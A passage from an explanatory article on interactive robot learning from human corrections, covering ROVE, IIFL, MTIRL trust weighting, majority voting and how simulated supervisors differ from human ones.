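In simulation, HG-DAgger was competitive when the supervisor was perfect. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisors, so soft guidance is most useful when the person steers badly.

Corrections are especially clumsy on humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (June 2026), the operator wears motion-capture equipment, has to match the robot's pose before taking over, and can't feel what its hands touch. Even skilled operators may hesitate or pull a hand back at first. ROVE therefore divides each rescued episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the end of the adaptation carries a further penalty of 500, the same as a failed attempt. The robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation get low values because they come before the larger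 penalty, which doesn't affect the recovery that follows it.

ROVE's critic also has to avoid being too pessimistic, since its data include many fumbled attempts. It uses an expectile loss,

|τ − 1[V̂ < V]| (V̂ − V)²

where V is the current estimate, V̂ is the value calculated from a recorded attempt, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V settles at the average. Suppose half the attempts from some state have a value of −100 and half have −300. The average is −200, but with τ = 0.9, V settles at −120, much closer to what a good attempt achieves. An unusually lucky attempt will also raise the estimate.

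The critic then marks about 30% of the action chunks as good, and the policy learns from these marks much as in RECAP. Unlike RECAP, which marks every correction as good, ROVE can mark a poor correction as bad. The critic scores situations rather than robot actions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the tasks themselves.

Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the corrections, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated when using it.

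The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation period is weaker. Moving the penalty to the moment of takeover cut success on the whiteboard task to 50%, but that version also lengthened the critic's time horizon, which by itself had lowered success from 80% to 65%. The fair comparison is therefore between 65% and 50%, or 13 and 10 successes in 20 trials each.

### The same person, a different response

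People also change how they supervise over time. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Some later changed their approach, and one began to step in as soon as the robot's difficulties persisted. An algorithm that treats takeovers as a fixed sign of bad behaviour could therefore register a decline in the robot's performance when the supervisor had only started to step in sooner.

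The robot's own improvement can have the same effect. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. In the dog-training experiments, praise and blame similarly depended on past behaviour.

Tiredness is another likely cause of inconsistency. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, participants compared only about 41 pairs of robot videos before a 30-minute limit and reported severe fatigue. One person was so tired that the next feedback method also felt more demanding. The study measured workload, so it doesn't show how much fatigue affected the quality of the answers.

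Asking the same person again will catch some careless mistakes but not a consistent bad habit. If the customer always grips mugs too near the rim, a hundred corrections will all show the same grip, and a method like BEE, which relies on consistency, will reinforce it.

### When both supervisors are right

A policy that averages one person's route to the left of a coffee table and another's to the right will drive into the table. Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, avoid this by training a network to give every possible action an energy E(s,a). The policy then chooses actions with probability

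π(a|s) = exp(−E(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy.

Supervisors who choose different routes can also make a robot uncertain when it needs no help, as in Fleet-DAgger's block-pushing test. Datta and colleagues therefore train two energy models and compare their whole distributions instead of single actions:

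D = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions from π₁ + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions from π₂

If both models give left and right equal energy, D is zero, whichever action each one chooses. If the first model gives left an energy of 0 and right an energy of 2, and the second does the reverse, D is about 3.0, and the robot has a reason to request help.

In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The table shows the average number of successes in three trials of 150 time steps.

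| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 2.0 |
| Ordinary policy with requests for help | 7.0 |
| Energy model without requests for help | 20.3 |
| IIFL | 36.3 |

The energy model accounts for much of the improvement, since even without help it did nearly three times as well as the ordinary policy with help. IIFL needed about as many resets as the energy model alone, and it took 82 times as much computation to choose an action as an ordinary policy did. Datta and colleagues also assume that every supervisor is nearly optimal. If one of the two routes led into the table, IIFL would learn that route too.

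### When somebody is wrong

If people disagree about whether the robot did the right thing, they can vote. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time, near the middle of the range for corrections in the *Q-OIL* study. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

A majority vote of five people is right 68.3% of the time, which is 8.3 percentage points better than one person. Reaching 90% would take about forty people.

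Even these small gains require independent errors. One person who votes five times and repeats the same mistakes is still right only 60% of the time. Different people can also share a mistake, such as when a camera hides the mug's handle from all of them. If everyone is wrong in the same 20% of cases, a majority vote can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many people vote. Voting also requires several people to judge the same moment, which is practical with recordings but not with live takeovers.

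In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people compared the movements of simulated robot hands. Most of their average preferences agreed with the group's, though some differed. Each person saw a different random sample of the movements, so part of the difference may come from what they were shown.

A system can do better than a simple vote if it learns whom to trust. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, give each trainer a trust score,

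trust = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

where α counts past evidence that the trainer was right and β counts evidence that they were wrong. A new trainer starts at 0.5. One with α = 17 and β = 1 has a score of 0.9, and one with α = 11 and β = 7 has 0.6.

Suppose a trainer with a trust of 0.9 calls an action good and two trainers with a trust of 0.6 call it bad. MTIRL combines their answers in two ways. The first assumes that their errors are independent. The probability of these answers is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the action is good and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is bad, which gives "good" a probability of 80%. The second is a vote weighted by trust, which gives "good" only 0.9/2.1, or 43%. The system relies on the weighted vote while it has little evidence about the trainers and moves towards the first method as evidence accumulates. With the evidence in this example, the weighted vote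 gets 10% of the weight, so the combined probability of "good" is 76%.

The system can also ask again if the same case comes up. It calculates its confidence as the difference between the probabilities of "good" and "bad", here 76% − 24% = 52%, and asks again with a probability of one minus its confidence, here 48%.

Guo and colleagues tested the combined method on questions answered by some of 50 simulated trainers. It was the most accurate in almost every setting, but plain voting was slightly better when all trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. In a grid world, a learner with five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average came about 90% of the way to the best solution, while a learner with one trainer came about 70% of the way. Re-asking only doubtful cases took about a tenth as many questions as asking every time.

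MTIRL has no access to the correct answers, so it updates its trust in each trainer according to whether that trainer agreed with the combined answer. If most trainers make the same mistake, a trainer who answers correctly loses trust. The experiments did not test this case because the simulated trainers made their errors independently.

### Simulated trainers and real ones

Many experiments on human feedback use programs in place of people, and studies that compare the two disagree about which teaches better. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents did worse with human labels than with synthetic ones. People got 5% to 10% of labels wrong. Adding random errors to synthetic labels at the same rate made little difference in most games but made agents do much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, so random mistakes explain only part of the gap.

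People did better than a program at giving feedback in the Pac-Man experiments of *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The program gave clearly bad feedback in some situations, and a person could approve of several good strategies at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) found no significant difference between agents trained by 11 people and agents trained by a program (p = 0.40), but a test this small could easily miss one.

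The choice of trainer can also affect some algorithms more than others. When *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) replaced human preferences with scripted ones, two methods performed about the same and a third method did significantly worse.

*B-Pref* (2021) builds human faults into its simulated teachers, which flip some answers at random, skip a comparison when neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and call close cases a tie. They can also give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. These faults are plausible, but the random flips are independent of one another, so they don't reproduce a person's habitual mistakes.

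*Q-OIL* tested simulated supervisors against its own human data. The table shows how well three rules predicted takeovers in recordings the researchers had set aside. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers the rule predicted.

| Rule for taking over | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people do | 8% | 8% |
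| When the robot's action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| When recent progress is poor | 18% | 61% |

The progress rule was the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. Its fitted threshold was a fall in V\* of 0.158 over nine steps, so it responds more to a robot losing progress than to one that is stuck.

A simulated supervisor can be wrong about individual takeovers and still be useful for comparing algorithms. When four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, only the progress rule, out of three rules, ranked the algorithms in the same order as the human results. HG-DAgger looked better when the simulated supervisor reacted to poor actions, and HIL-SERL looked better when takeovers were random. RLIF's own simulations used supervisors who react to poor actions, and there it beat the DAgger variants by a wide margin. With the four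 people supervising, RLIF failed to learn either task in the time allowed.
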